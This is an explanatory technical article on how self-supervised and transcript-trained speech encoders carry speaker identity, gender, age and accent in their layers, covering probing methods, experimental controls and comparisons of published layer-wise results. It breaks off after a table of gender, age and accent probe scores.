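# Speaker Identity, Gender, Age and Accent in Speech Model Representations

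## How does a speech model turn a voice into vectors, and how are traits read from them?

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, each a list of several hundred numbers, and transforms that sequence layer by layer. Engineers build speech recognisers, translation systems and voice assistants on these encoders. Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper recur throughout the research on speaker information. Their training uses no labels for a speaker's identity, gender, age or accent, but a small classifier that receives only the vectors can often predict the gender recorded for a speaker, identify the speaker from a list of more than a thousand people, and predict age and accent better than chance.

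Researchers call such a classifier a probe. A trait is readable when a probe predicts it well above chance. This shows that a classifier can find the information, but not that the encoder uses it. Readable traits matter for privacy, because a stored vector may identify the speaker, and for fairness, because speech recognisers make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. How much a probe score proves depends heavily on the experimental set-up.

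### Where a voice carries its traits

Speech begins at the vocal folds, which open and close roughly 100 to 120 times a second in a typical adult man and around 200 times in a typical adult woman. Listeners hear that rate as pitch. The throat, mouth and nasal passages then strengthen some frequencies, called resonances, and weaken others. A longer vocal tract has lower resonances, so they differ between men and women, between children and adults, and from one person to the next. Voice quality (breathiness, creak, roughness) tends to change with age, and older speakers tend to talk more slowly. Accent shows up mainly in pronunciation, such as the vowel in "bath" or whether the "r" in "car" is pronounced, and in rhythm and intonation. All these cues, combined with personal habits of speech, convey a speaker's identity, which has no cue of its own.

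The cues for these traits overlap, which complicates experiments on them. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, treat gender as a stand-in for timbre, the stable colour of a voice, and count pitch, tempo and energy separately as prosody. But a gender classifier can be fairly accurate using pitch alone. In these studies, "gender" means only the male or female label in a corpus's records. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, call their labels for sex, age and accent operational groupings, and warn against treating them as complete measurements of identity, biology or linguistic background.

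### Four encoders and their training

The oldest of the four, *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), is the easiest to follow. It passes the raw waveform, 16,000 numbers a second, through seven convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal. The first layer moves its filters five samples at a time, and each later layer moves two positions at a time along the previous layer's output. Together these steps span 320 samples (5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so the layers produce one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound. The vectors then go through a Transformer, a stack of layers in which every position can draw on every other. The Base version has 12 Transformer layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while the Large version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

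Training hides about half of the time steps, in spans that average 299 milliseconds, by putting one shared filler vector in their place. At each hidden step t the Transformer produces an output cₜ, and the task is to match it to the true sound unit qₜ among 100 wrong candidates, the distractors. The units come from an inventory that the model learns as it goes, two codebooks of 320 entries each, which allow 102,400 combinations. The loss is

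L = −log [ exp(sim(cₜ, qₜ)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(cₜ, q̃)/κ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, κ is a scaling constant of 0.1, and the sum runs over the true unit and all the distractors. A smaller additional term encourages even use of the codebooks.

Baevski and colleagues draw the distractors from the same recording as the true unit. In an audiobook that normally means the same reader, so recognising the voice does little to help the model pick the true unit. They also tried training without the inventory, using the continuous vectors as targets. Accuracy at picking the right candidate rose from 62 to 78 per cent, but the word error rate in transcription also rose, from 7.97 to 8.58 per cent. They attribute this to details of the recording, including speaker and background, which make the task easier but teach the model less about speech in general. That explanation fits a little awkwardly with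 distractors from the same recording, since a voice that stays constant can't distinguish one moment from another. Presumably the model relies mostly on details that change during the recording, such as pitch or room noise. The designers still treated speaker information as a nuisance and chose a target that holds less of it, although the loss doesn't penalise speaker information in the layers above.

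HuBERT keeps the architecture and the masking and turns the matching task into ordinary classification. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, first describe every frame of 960 hours of audiobook speech by 39 numbers based on mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of the shape of the sound spectrum. They sort the frames into 100 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar points. The cluster numbers become the labels, and the model learns to predict them for the hidden frames only:

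L = −Σ log p(zₜ | masked recording), summed over the hidden steps t

where zₜ is the cluster number of frame t. After this first round Hsu and colleagues cluster the model's own sixth-layer vectors, this time into 500 groups, and train again on the new labels. The larger versions learn from 60,000 hours, with labels from the ninth layer of the second-round model.

Hsu and colleagues stress that it matters more for the labels to be consistent than correct. The labels probably also carry some information about the speaker. MFCCs reflect the speaker's vocal tract as well as the sound being made, so the same vowel from two people may well land in different clusters. Where that happens, information about the voice helps the model predict the hidden label, so training encourages the model to encode it even without speaker labels.

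WavLM's training objective comes closest to being about speakers. *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's task but overlays another sound on part of the recording in 20 per cent of the training utterances. The added sound is another person's speech, except in the larger versions of the model, where it is background noise one time in ten. It covers less than half of the recording, so the original speaker remains the main one. The labels still come from the clean recording, so to predict them well the model has to separate the main voice from the other one. No label identifies either speaker, however, and the overlays mostly helped the model keep simultaneous voices apart, with little effect on speaker identification. When Chen and colleagues trained the Base model without them, its accuracy at choosing the speaker from a fixed list fell only from 84.51 to 84.39 per cent, while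 its error rate at diarisation, the task of working out who spoke when, rose from 4.55 to 6.03 per cent.

Whisper alone learns from transcripts. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, collected 680,000 hours of audio with matching text from the internet. The input is a log-Mel spectrogram, which records the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Two convolution layers halve the frame rate, so a 30-second segment becomes 1,500 vectors. The encoder's Transformer layers rework them, and a second network, the decoder, writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) gives the objective as a product of next-token probabilities:

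P(y | x) = Π P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

Here x is the audio and y is the text, and training raises the probability of the correct transcript. The decoder also outputs a token for one of 99 languages before it outputs the words. Of everything the model is trained to predict, this token is the closest to a speaker trait.

Early Whisper models unintentionally learned to guess speakers' names, because many transcripts on the internet include them. The guesses were plausible but almost always wrong, since 30 seconds of audio is rarely enough to identify the speaker. Radford and colleagues then trained the models briefly on transcripts without such annotations, and the names disappeared. This changed what the decoder writes, but it doesn't show whether the encoder's vectors changed.

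| Encoder | Input | What training rewards | Hours of audio | Layers × vector size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Waveform | Finding the true sound unit among 100 distractors | 960 or 53,200 | 12 × 768 or 24 × 1,024 |
| HuBERT | Waveform | Predicting the cluster of each hidden frame | 960 or 60,000 | 12 × 768, 24 × 1,024 or 48 × 1,280 |
| WavLM | Waveform, with overlays in a fifth of utterances | Predicting the cluster in the clean original | 960 or 94,000 | 12 × 768 or 24 × 1,024 |
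| Whisper | Log-Mel spectrogram | Writing the transcript | 680,000 | 4 × 384 up to 32 × 1,280 |

These objectives leave out speaker traits for a practical reason. Self-supervised training takes its targets from the audio itself, so it needs no labels, and Whisper's labels are text that already accompanied the audio. Speaker information enters the vectors as a by-product. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, points out that in contrastive training, the choice of contrasting samples shapes what the vectors keep and what they ignore. Ignoring the speaker entirely would still be a poor strategy for any of the four, because a given vowel's resonances differ from one vocal tract to another, and some estimate of the voice helps to identify the vowel.

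### From a recording to a prediction

Each Transformer layer produces a complete sequence of vectors, and a probe can read any of them. A 24-layer encoder has 25 sequences to probe if one counts the input to the first layer, as Bourrel and colleagues do. Some studies train a separate probe for every layer to see where a trait is easiest to read. Others use a weighted mixture of all layers and learn the weights during training. *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021), the benchmark that made the mixture popular, trains lightweight prediction heads on top of one frozen encoder for many speech tasks. Frozen means the encoder's parameters stay fixed, so only the probe learns from the speaker labels.

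Recordings vary in length and a simple probe needs an input of fixed size. The usual solution is to average over time:

h = (1/T) Σ hₜ

where hₜ is the vector at step t and T the number of steps. Ten seconds of speech give about 500 vectors, and averaging turns them into one. The operation suits speaker traits. Sounds that come and go partly cancel, while anything constant through the recording, such as the length of the vocal tract, survives. It suits accent less well, because the order of sounds is lost and with it much of the rhythm.

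Averaging can also make h depend partly on the length of the clip. Bourrel and colleagues pad short clips to 30 seconds and include the padding in the average, a limitation they acknowledge. For a five-second clip, five sixths of the averaged positions are then silence. If teenagers in a corpus recorded shorter clips than people in their forties, an age probe could predict age partly from clip length.

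The linear probe then computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row per class, and b has one number per class. Multiplying a row of W by h and adding the matching number from b gives the score for that class, which is higher when h points in the direction of the row. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts W and b until these fit the labels. With two classes, the probe is a flat boundary through the space of vectors, with "male" on one side and "female" on the other. If such a simple boundary works on new recordings, the trait is easy to extract from the representation.

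### Two speaker tasks and how to score them

In closed-set speaker identification, the probe picks which person on a fixed list produced a recording. The corpus that Chiu and colleagues use has 1,327 speakers, so even moderate accuracy is far above chance. But every speaker in the test must also appear in the training data, so the score doesn't directly measure performance on new speakers.

A speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person, for speakers who were not in its training data. It turns each recording into a single vector, measures how similar the two vectors are, and accepts the pair if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system accept fewer different-speaker pairs but reject more same-speaker pairs. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of same-speaker pairs rejected equals the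 share of different-speaker pairs accepted. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. In the SUPERB results that Chen and colleagues published, WavLM Large has an equal error rate of 3.77 per cent, so it makes the wrong decision on about four in a hundred pairs of either kind.

Identification and verification can rank encoders differently. In the same results, HuBERT Large scores higher than HuBERT Base at identification, 90.33 per cent to 81.42, but does worse at verification, with a higher equal error rate of 5.98 per cent against 5.11. A claim that one encoder "contains more speaker information" than another therefore needs to specify the task.

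For gender, age and accent, accuracy is misleading when the classes are unequal in size. On a test set of 90 men and 10 women, a probe that always predicts "male" is 90 per cent accurate. Macro-F1 addresses this by computing an F1 score for each class and taking their unweighted average. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the probe's predictions for a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's members that it correctly identifies. In the example, F1 is 0.95 for men and 0 for women, so macro-F1 is 0.47.

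Bourrel and colleagues use macro-F1 for that reason, and they also report the score that uniform random guessing would get on the same test set. That score is 0.500 for the two gender labels. For the five accent groups it is 0.190 rather than 0.200, because the groups range from 128 to 404 clips and the small ones lower the average.

### Why the size of the probe matters

A linear probe for two classes on vectors of 768 numbers has 2 × 768 weights and 2 constants, or 1,538 parameters. Chiu and colleagues use a larger probe, a network with a hidden layer of 500 units between the vector and the answer. For their 1,327 speakers and a 768-number encoder, this network has 768 × 500 + 500 parameters up to the hidden layer and 500 × 1,327 + 1,327 after it, about 1.05 million in total.

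Most of that difference comes from the number of speakers. A linear probe for 1,327 speakers would have about 1.02 million parameters, nearly as many as the probe with a hidden layer. With two gender classes, the hidden layer raises the count from 1,538 to 385,502, a factor of about 250. More importantly, the hidden layer lets the probe draw curved boundaries and compute new features.

A probe with that freedom may do processing that the encoder did not. The extreme case is a large network that receives no encoder output. The SUPERB results include a baseline that uses filterbank energies, which describe the spectrum without any learning. With light prediction heads, this baseline yields close to zero accuracy at identification and an equal error rate of 9.56 per cent at verification. Chen and colleagues also trained a specialised speaker-recognition network, ECAPA-TDNN, on filterbank input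 and got the verification error down to about 1.1 per cent, so the filterbanks clearly contain the information needed to tell speakers apart. They used more training data and added artificial noise, so network size doesn't explain the whole improvement.

An encoder computes its vectors from the waveform, so by information theory they cannot hold more information about the speaker than the waveform does. But a layer can arrange that information so that a simple classifier can read it. A high score from a linear probe is evidence that the layer has done this, while a more powerful probe may score well only because the information has not been destroyed.

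Small probes, by contrast, can miss information that a representation holds in a more complicated form, as Chiu and colleagues note. A linear probe that scores at chance is therefore not enough to show that a trait is absent or has been removed.

### Controls, and the problem of familiar speakers

The simplest check on a probe's accuracy is to compare it with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In the corpus that Chiu and colleagues use, recordings from emotional-speech collections make up 16 per cent, and everything else is labelled "Neutral". A probe that always answered "Neutral" would therefore be right at least about 84 per cent of the time. The emotion accuracies of 92 to 96 per cent on their validation data are a real improvement on that baseline, but a much smaller one than on the one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly among eight emotions.

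Another control replaces the encoder with a copy that has the same architecture but random weights. Random filters still preserve much of the pitch and spectrum, so a probe may score above chance on their output. Only the amount by which the probe scores higher on the trained encoder is due to training.

To test the probe itself, the experimenter assigns labels at random and retrains it. Its accuracy on the training recordings then measures only its capacity to memorise, and success on the test recordings would reveal a fault in the experiment. A stricter version shuffles labels by speaker, so that each person keeps one random label across all of their recordings. If the same speakers appear in both training and test sets, the probe can succeed by recognising them, a problem that particularly affects gender probes.

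A linear probe could in principle score well on randomly assigned labels if its training and test recordings come from the same people. Suppose each speaker's recordings cluster tightly around one point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a coin toss decides the "gender" of each of 1,327 speakers. Cover's theorem counts the ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points in general position. For 1,327 points in 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can produce nearly every possible division into two groups, and the proportion drops to one half only at 1,538 points. The probe could therefore almost certainly fit the coin tosses. It would also score well on test recordings from the same speakers, because they fall into the same clusters, but it would be right only half the time on new speakers. Real recordings scatter and overlap, so probes fit random labels less well in practice.

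The same thing can happen with real gender labels. Chiu and colleagues split their data by utterance, with 212,400 recordings for training and 23,603 for validation. That leaves about 160 training recordings per speaker, so the voices in the validation set were very likely in the training set too. Their speaker probe on wav2vec 2.0 Base identified the speaker in 84.3 per cent of the validation recordings. A classifier that only identified the speaker this way and looked up that person's gender would be right in those cases and about half of the rest, or roughly 92 per cent overall. It would do better if it mostly confused people of the same gender. The gender probe reached 99.1 per cent, so a lookup of this quality doesn't explain the whole score, but this design doesn't reveal how much it contributes. Chiu and colleagues list the split among their limitations, along with a final test set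 of only 200 recordings, on which a score near 85 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus five points.

The remedy is to put all of a person's recordings in either the training data or the test data. Bourrel and colleagues do this with English clips from Mozilla Common Voice, a crowd-sourced corpus, so that no contributor identifier appears in both. The best macro-F1 for gender is still above 0.92 in each of the three encoders they probed, so memorised speakers cannot explain why gender is so readable.

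Closed-set identification can't be tested on new speakers, because by definition it chooses among speakers the system already knows. If someone made every recording in one room with one microphone, the system can recognise them by the room and microphone rather than by their voice. Testing on recordings from a different session reduces this risk, and speaker verification across sessions, using people the system has never encountered, reduces it further.

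## Which layers carry speaker identity?

In most self-supervised encoders, probes identify speakers best from the early layers, and accuracy falls towards the layers most useful for recognising words. There are many exceptions, including some large models in which accuracy seems to rise again near the output. Studies also disagree about wav2vec 2.0 Base, with one finding the peak at layer 9 of 12 and another at layers 2 to 4. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how researchers average the vectors and train their probes.

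### Eleven encoders and 1,327 speakers

Chiu and colleagues made the widest comparison, probing every layer of 11 models from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM families and from UniSpeech-SAT, which adds speaker-aware training to HuBERT. They used TextrolSpeech, a corpus of over 330 hours of English that combines audiobook readings, the multi-speaker collection VCTK and five sets of emotional speech. For each layer, the probe classified each recording as one of 1,327 speakers from a single averaged vector. Layer 0 is the output of the convolutional layers, before the first Transformer layer.

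| Model | Transformer layers | Best layer for speaker | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 12 | 9 | 81.6 | 87.0 |
| HuBERT Base | 12 | 4 | 71.7 | 78.5 |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | 12 | 0 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base-Plus | 12 | 0 | 77.9 | 76.0 |
| WavLM Base | 12 | 0 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| WavLM Base-Plus | 12 | 0 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 24 | 5 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
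| HuBERT Large | 24 | 3 | 95.2 | 95.0 |
| UniSpeech-SAT Large | 24 | 4 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| WavLM Large | 24 | 4 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| HuBERT XLarge | 48 | 7 | 95.5 | 96.0 |

In all five larger models, speaker accuracy peaks above 94 per cent in the first quarter of the layers. It then generally declines through the middle and final layers, while accuracy for tempo, which depends more on the words, keeps rising. In some of the Large and XLarge models, however, speaker accuracy rises again in the last layers. Chiu and colleagues present this as evidence against the common view that the final layers hold only linguistic content.

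The exact layer numbers are not very reliable. The table lists the layer with the highest accuracy on the test set, which has only 200 recordings and a margin of error of about five points. Neighbouring layers can easily swap ranks by chance, and picking the best of 13, 25 or 49 layers favours those that scored high by chance. The layer-by-layer curves, including the late recovery, come from the same 200 recordings. The validation set is over a hundred times larger and has a margin of about half a point, so its column better shows how well the speaker can be identified from the chosen layer.

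Some models rank differently on the test and validation sets. HuBERT Base scores higher than UniSpeech-SAT Base-Plus on the test set (78.5 per cent against 76.0) but lower on the validation set (71.7 against 77.9).

Four of the six smaller models peak at layer 0, but some of their accuracy there may come from the recording equipment. Each layer-0 vector covers only 25 milliseconds, and averaging the vectors over a recording gives something like its average spectrum, which depends on the vocal tract, the microphone and the room. TextrolSpeech mixes collections from different places, and its training and validation data share speakers, probably often in the same recording set-up.

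### Do small encoders really hold less?

The table suggests that Large models encode the speaker far better than Base models. Part of that gap may come from the probe's training. Chiu and colleagues trained each probe for a single pass through 212,400 recordings in batches of 1,024, which makes about 207 updates. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, and Adam typically changes a weight by no more than about that amount per update, so a weight could move by roughly 0.2 in total. If an encoder's vectors contain small numbers, the probe needs large weights to separate 1,327 speakers, and training may end before the weights get large enough. The probe also receives shorter vectors from Base models, with 768 numbers instead of 1,024.

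Two sets of results on SUPERB's identification task support this suspicion. The WavLM paper by Chen and colleagues reports the first. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues, 2024) reports the second, from a rerun of the task with the same frozen encoders. Both used a learned mixture of all layers.

| Model | Chen and colleagues, SUPERB (%) | Ashihara and colleagues, SUPERB (%) | Chiu and colleagues, best layer, validation (%) |
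|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 81.4 | 66.6 | 71.7 |
| WavLM Base | 84.5 | 62.2 | 81.8 |
| WavLM Base-Plus | 89.4 | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| HuBERT Large | 90.3 | 89.4 | 95.2 |
| WavLM Large | 95.5 | 92.9 | 98.6 |

Between the two SUPERB runs, the Base models lose 15 to 22 points and the Large models lose fewer than three. The encoders did not change, so the difference must come from something outside them, most likely the training of the prediction head. The Base models seem to contain speaker information that takes longer training or better settings to extract. The order of the Base models also changes between columns, with WavLM Base beating HuBERT Base by ten points in one and losing by four in another. The Large models' advantage appears in all three columns and is probably real, but it could be anywhere from about six to twenty points between WavLM Base-Plus and WavLM Large, which were trained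 on the same 94,000 hours of speech.

### Comparison with models built to recognise speakers

Chiu and colleagues also ran their probe on five dedicated speaker-recognition networks, versions of ECAPA-TDNN, ResNet and CAM++, which were trained on speaker labels and produce one vector per recording. Speaker identification accuracy on the validation set was 98.0 to 98.4 per cent for these networks. WavLM Large matched them at 98.6 per cent, although it was trained without speaker labels. The probe predicted gender equally well from the dedicated networks, but prosody less well. Its accuracy for pitch level was 84 to 86 per cent, against 92 to 93 per cent from the encoders, and for tempo about 68 per cent, against 82 to 88 per cent.

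The dedicated networks are more accurate on SUPERB, where Ashihara and colleagues measured 98.5 per cent identification accuracy for an ECAPA-TDNN with speaker labels and 92.9 per cent for WavLM Large. The TextrolSpeech task may be easier. A general encoder may also be able to use traces of the room and microphone in the TextrolSpeech recordings, which designers of speaker-recognition systems try to suppress.

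A network can also learn to recognise speakers without labels if its training task is about whole recordings. In a method called DINO, the network receives several random segments of one recording, each with different noise or echo added, and learns to give them matching outputs. Because the segments share a voice but contain different words, the outputs come to represent the voice. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (Lepage and Dehak, 2026) found that DINO performs best among such methods, although it is very sensitive to training settings. The DINO network that Ashihara and colleagues tested has 15 million parameters, against 316 million for WavLM Large, but identified speakers more accurately, at 97.6 per cent. It was worse at recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, with an error rate of 33.8 per cent against WavLM Large's 4.3 per cent.

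### Single frames and whole recordings

A stricter test is to identify the speaker from a single frame's vector instead of an average. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with logistic regression, a linear probe, in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*. They used recordings of 40 audiobook readers, with at least eight minutes of speech each, and split each reader's recordings evenly between training and testing. They probed data2vec, CPC, the Base versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, and the version of WavLM trained on more data, along with untrained copies of HuBERT and CPC.

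Accuracy at identifying speakers from a single frame varied far more between models than accuracy at recognising phonemes did. In the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec, it was lower than in the untrained network, whose weights are random.

This result is less drastic than it sounds, because the untrained network improves with depth. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that its later layers draw on more context and so in effect average over the whole recording, which leaves a summary of the voice in every frame. A trained network learns to use context selectively, and each frame in its late layers mostly represents the sound being spoken at that moment.

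A simple model shows how much averaging matters. Suppose the vector at time t is

hₜ = s + cₜ

where s depends on the speaker and stays constant, and cₜ depends on the current sound and varies around zero with variance σ². A probe on single frames has to find s among variations of size σ. The average over a recording with N independent sounds is s plus a remainder of variance σ²/N. Ten seconds of speech contain something like 100 sounds, so averaging makes the interference about ten times smaller. A layer where content swamps the voice in every frame can therefore still identify speakers very well from whole recordings.

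Differences in averaging could explain the conflicting results for wav2vec 2.0 Base. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) averaged over single speech sounds, each a handful of frames long, and used linear probes on 40 speakers per language. Accuracy peaked around layers 2 to 4 and was lower in layers 5 to 9, where information about the sounds of the particular language is strongest. Chiu and colleagues averaged over whole recordings and found the peak at layer 9. Averaging is the most likely explanation, but it is unproven because neither study ran both kinds of probe on the same recordings.

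Gubian and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese, and tested each on all four languages and on Thai. Phoneme probes did better when the training and test languages matched, but speaker probes did not. Speaker accuracy was lower on Mandarin throughout, but this probably reflects a labelling problem. The corpus's file names suggest 60 speakers where its documentation lists 40, so some speakers may have had more than one label, and the probe would have been marked wrong for confusing them.

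The results also can't be compared directly with those of the larger study, because the chance levels differ. A random guess is right 2.5 per cent of the time with 40 speakers and 0.08 per cent of the time with 1,327. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes more generally that probe accuracies depend on the number of labels and how they are distributed, so one can't use them to rank two kinds of information.

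### The collapse near the end of wav2vec 2.0

Speaker accuracy in the late layers of wav2vec 2.0 may be so low partly because of the checkpoint Mohamed and colleagues used, which they list as "base-960h". Facebook's *Wav2Vec2-Base-960h* model page describes a checkpoint of that name as pretrained and then fine-tuned on 960 hours of speech for transcription. This fine-tuning could lower speaker accuracy in the last layers. Their label for data2vec has the same ending, but their label for HuBERT does not, and HuBERT's accuracy showed no such fall. The paper presents all of the models as self-supervised, so the fine-tuning is inferred only from the checkpoint names.

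Transcription training can't be the whole explanation, because Gubian and colleagues used the version without it and still found a severe drop at layer 11 in the English and French models. In the French model, layers 11 and 12 were worse than an untrained network. The average length of the vectors at each layer did not account for the drop in the English model.

Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *InsideSSL*, came across the same region without using speaker labels. They measured how evenly a recording's frames spread over the available directions, with the entropy

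E = −Σ λᵣ log λᵣ

where λᵣ is the share of the vectors' total energy along direction r. If a few directions dominate, E is low. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, most models begin near 0.82 and end near 0.75. Wav2vec 2.0 Base collapses at layer 11, almost to the level of a plain spectrogram. A probe on such a layer has few directions left in which speakers can differ noticeably.

Sadok and Alameda-Pineda also altered recordings with noise, pitch shifts and gaps, and measured how closely the vectors of two altered copies matched. HuBERT and WavLM stayed stable through their final layers, but wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec became much less stable at about 90 per cent of their depth. The late layers of these two models also did worst in the single-frame study, which suggests that the cause lies in their original training. Gubian and colleagues suspect the architecture, but HuBERT Base has largely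 the same architecture, so the training objective seems a better candidate. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda list the inventory of sound units, the output projection and the course of optimisation as possible causes, but do not settle on one.

### Learned layer weights and the deep layers

The layer weights learned in SUPERB offer another way to locate speaker information. Ashihara and colleagues found that speaker tasks on WavLM Large relied mainly on layers up to 12, while tasks involving phonemes and meaning relied on later layers. Chen and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in the WavLM paper, where the bottom layers were most important for speaker tasks in the Base models and the middle layers were most important in the Large ones.

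Weights are weaker evidence than accuracies. A layer with small values in its vectors needs a larger weight to make the same contribution, so Chen and colleagues normalised for this. Neighbouring layers also hold much the same information, and training can put the weight on either. *VARAN* (2025), a paper on adapting speech encoders, cites earlier research in which the weights did not correlate with how well each layer performed alone. For some models and tasks, the best single layer beat the weighted mixture.

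Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Self-Supervised Learning for Speech Recognition Benefit Speaker Recognition?*, used integrated gradients, which accounts for both the weight and the size of the vectors. The method gradually scales the input up from zero and adds up how strongly the final score responds to each layer along the way. With the encoder frozen, most of the contribution came from the convolutional output and the first Transformer layer, earlier than in the other studies. This may be because they attached a full ECAPA-TDNN to the encoder. That model can identify speakers from filterbanks, so it benefits more from raw detail than from the encoder's processing, whereas a small probe would do better with a layer where some of the speaker information has already been extracted.

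Differences in layer numbering explain little of the variation in reported peaks. A study that numbers the input to the first Transformer layer 1 instead of 0 will report every peak one layer later, so a peak at layer 3 could be reported at layer 4, but not at layer 9. Model size matters more, because layer 4 is a third of the way through a Base model but a sixth of the way through a Large one.

Ashihara and colleagues found some independent support for the late recovery. They compared each layer of WavLM Large with the final layer of their dedicated speaker networks, using 5,004 clips from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity recordings. They used linear centred kernel alignment, which measures whether the same inputs are similar in both layers and needs no probe. The early layers and layers 21 to 23 resembled the speaker networks. Layers 13 to 22 were unlike the rest of the model, apparently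 because they specialise in words and meaning. The smaller WavLM Base showed no such block, but Base-Plus, which is the same size and was trained on far more data, had the beginnings of one around layer 11.

The recovery plausibly occurs because the last layers have to produce the training target. WavLM Large predicts clusters that come from HuBERT's ninth layer, and those clusters describe sounds more than meanings, so acoustic detail may become useful again just before the output. Not all newer results show the recovery. *INSPIRE* (2026), a benchmark for finding recordings that match an instruction, tested each layer of HuBERT Large and WavLM Large on VCTK, where the speaker matters most. Retrieval peaked in the lower to middle layers and then declined. The early peak is therefore much better established than the late one, although VCTK is also part of the corpus that Chiu and colleagues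 used.

### Why masked prediction keeps the voice

None of these encoders was trained to identify speakers. To find out why they are still good at speaker tasks, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained several on the same 960 hours of speech, varying the objective and the labels. They then added an ECAPA-TDNN and trained it for speaker verification, first with the encoder frozen and then with both being trained. The figures here are equal error rates on the standard VoxCeleb1 test list.

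| Input to the verification network | Equal error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Filterbanks, no encoder | 1.01 |
| Untrained encoder | 3.70 |
| Encoder trained on transcripts | 1.16 |
| Encoder trained to reconstruct filterbanks | 0.98 |
| Encoder trained with the wav2vec 2.0 objective | 0.97 |
| Encoder trained with the HuBERT objective | 0.84 |

The untrained encoder performs much worse than the filterbanks, so the Transformer's structure does not help by itself. All three methods that train the encoder to predict hidden speech improve on the filterbanks, but an encoder of the same design trained on transcripts does not.

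HuBERT doesn't need speaker information in its training labels to perform well at speaker verification. Chen, Wu and colleagues varied the labels and found error rates of 0.87 per cent with MFCC clusters, 0.88 to 0.90 with labels from a random projection of the filterbanks, and 0.87 with phoneme labels, which are the same whoever speaks. Speaker information in the labels does seem to affect where the encoder represents speaker identity. When the encoder was frozen, the Transformer layers contributed more if the labels came from MFCC clusters or random projections, which preserve acoustic detail.

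The last stage of training also changed the encoder, so these error rates measure how good a starting point the original encoder is for speaker verification. They are only indirect evidence of what its vectors contained.

Learning to predict phonemes probably preserves information about the voice because the model has to fill a gap from the surrounding speech, and an estimate of the speaker's vocal tract helps it interpret that speech. The estimate becomes less useful once the model has identified the sounds, which fits the usual peak in speaker information in the lower layers. Transformers also add each layer's result to its input instead of replacing it, so information about the voice tends to persist unless a later layer cancels it, and the training objective doesn't directly reward cancelling it.

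WavLM's mixed recordings should make an estimate of the voice more useful. The second voice comes from another recording in the same training batch and can be up to 5 decibels louder or quieter than the first. To predict the right labels during the overlap, the model has to follow the voice that was there before or continues afterwards, so it needs some information about how that voice sounds.

The mixing improves speaker recognition modestly. Without it, WavLM Base's verification error rate on SUPERB rises from 4.69 to 4.91 per cent, and identification barely changes. Chen, Wu and colleagues compared HuBERT and WavLM after training both on 94,000 hours. Their error rates were nearly equal on the standard list, at 0.73 and 0.74 per cent. On the hardest list, where both speakers in a pair share gender and nationality, WavLM's error rate was clearly lower, at 1.48 per cent against 1.73 for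 HuBERT. The mixing may help mainly with finer distinctions between voices.

More data and larger models matter more than the mixing. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from 960 to 94,000 hours and kept the same 12-layer design, verification error on SUPERB fell from 4.69 to 4.07 per cent. That drop was nearly three times the effect of the mixing, although the larger training run also included some background noise. Doubling the number of layers lowered the error further, to 3.77 per cent.

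## How well can gender, age and accent be read, and from which layers?

Probes predict gender almost perfectly from nearly every layer of a speech encoder. They predict accent fairly well, mostly from the middle layers, and age only roughly. The clearest comparison comes from Bourrel and colleagues, who tested all three traits on the same encoders and corpus, using test speakers who were absent from the training data.

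### Three traits in three encoders

The encoders were Whisper-medium, HuBERT Large and wav2vec 2.0 Large, which all have 24 Transformer layers. Bourrel and colleagues used versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 already fine-tuned to transcribe speech, because the experiment also counted transcription errors. For each trait, they took 100,000 training clips and 1,500 test clips from the English part of Common Voice, although only 1,237 of the test clips had a usable age label. The age groups run by decade from teens to fifties. The accent groups are England, the United States, India and South Asia, Canada, and Australia.

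The table gives the best macro-F1 for each combination, with the layer that produced it.

| Trait | Chance | Whisper-medium | HuBERT Large | wav2vec 2.0 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 classes) | 0.500 | 0.941 (layer 9) | 0.939 (layer 12) | 0.924 (layer 10) |
| Age (5 classes) | 0.199 | 0.397 (layer 13) | 0.375 (layer 8) | 0.354 (layer 6) |
| Accent (5 classes) | 0.190 | 0.696 (layer 17) | 0.649 (layer 13) | 0.544 (layer 11) |

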